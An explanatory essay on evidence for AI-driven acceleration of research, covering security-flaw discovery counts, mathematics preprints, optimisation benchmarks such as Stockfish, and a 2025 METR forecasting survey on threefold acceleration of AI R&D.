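Discoveries of security flaws in software have accelerated sharply. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. The number of more serious flaws generally grew less, and the number that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly than the total, though attacks can come months or years after a discovery.

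Mathematics had probably accelerated too, but the change was harder to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the preprint server arXiv doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. But counting papers can exaggerate progress, and *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no sign that arXiv papers contained more figures, tables or theorems than before. Cunningham and Rush considered the three solutions only weak evidence of acceleration, though AI has since proved more famous conjectures.

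The third group, optimisation, most resembles the work of improving AI algorithms, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of the group's seven series. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year. Its developers credited a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. AI contributed to records in the NanoGPT speedrun and in a similar contest for image recognition, but not enough to visibly change the trend.

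Cunningham and Rush find this result somewhat puzzling, because optimisation is easy to check and so should be one of the first kinds of research to benefit from AI. They suggest that people may have spent much more on using AI to find security flaws than to improve chess programs. Optimisation may also be harder for language models, or companies may be keeping their discoveries secret.

Companies could plausibly be keeping advances secret, particularly in AI research. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, and Anthropic limits how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier AI. Several of the series are also too sparse to reveal a recent change. The Hutter Prize for compressing text has had no new record since 2023, and the optimisation software Gurobi gets one major release a year. The results are good evidence that AI had not transformed public work on algorithms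 by August, but weak evidence about the leading companies.

The security data could also help test for growth spurts. If AI mostly finds easy-to-find flaws, discoveries in a program like cURL should peak and then fall until a better AI model arrives. If discoveries keep rising with the same AI models, the supply of such flaws is larger than we would expect from the apple-picking model. Either result would be evidence of how quickly AI uses up easy improvements, although finding a flaw is quite different from designing a training method.

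### A forecast from 2025

Forecasters tried to estimate the probability of a large acceleration before most of this evidence existed. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, published in August 2025, METR surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* defines a threefold acceleration as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

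The experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%. When both groups assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Both groups were small, and METR says the experts were not representative of the field.

The original probabilities now look low, especially the superforecasters'. If effective compute grew about tenfold a year between 2018 and 2024, a threefold acceleration means thousandfold growth a year, or about 45 ECI points a year. Anthropic has recently been gaining about 29 points a year on its own version of the index. The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027. If Anthropic started that period at 29 points a year and sped up steadily, it would have to reach about 60 points a year by the end of 2028 to average 45.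 The pace would have to double again, which is a lot, but it has roughly doubled within the past year.

A threefold acceleration could still fizzle out, because full automation could cause a jump of that size even if feedback were too weak to sustain it. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a note that presents such a case. Forecasters would do better to ask whether the second year of rapid progress will be faster than the first, after allowing for growth in staff and chips.
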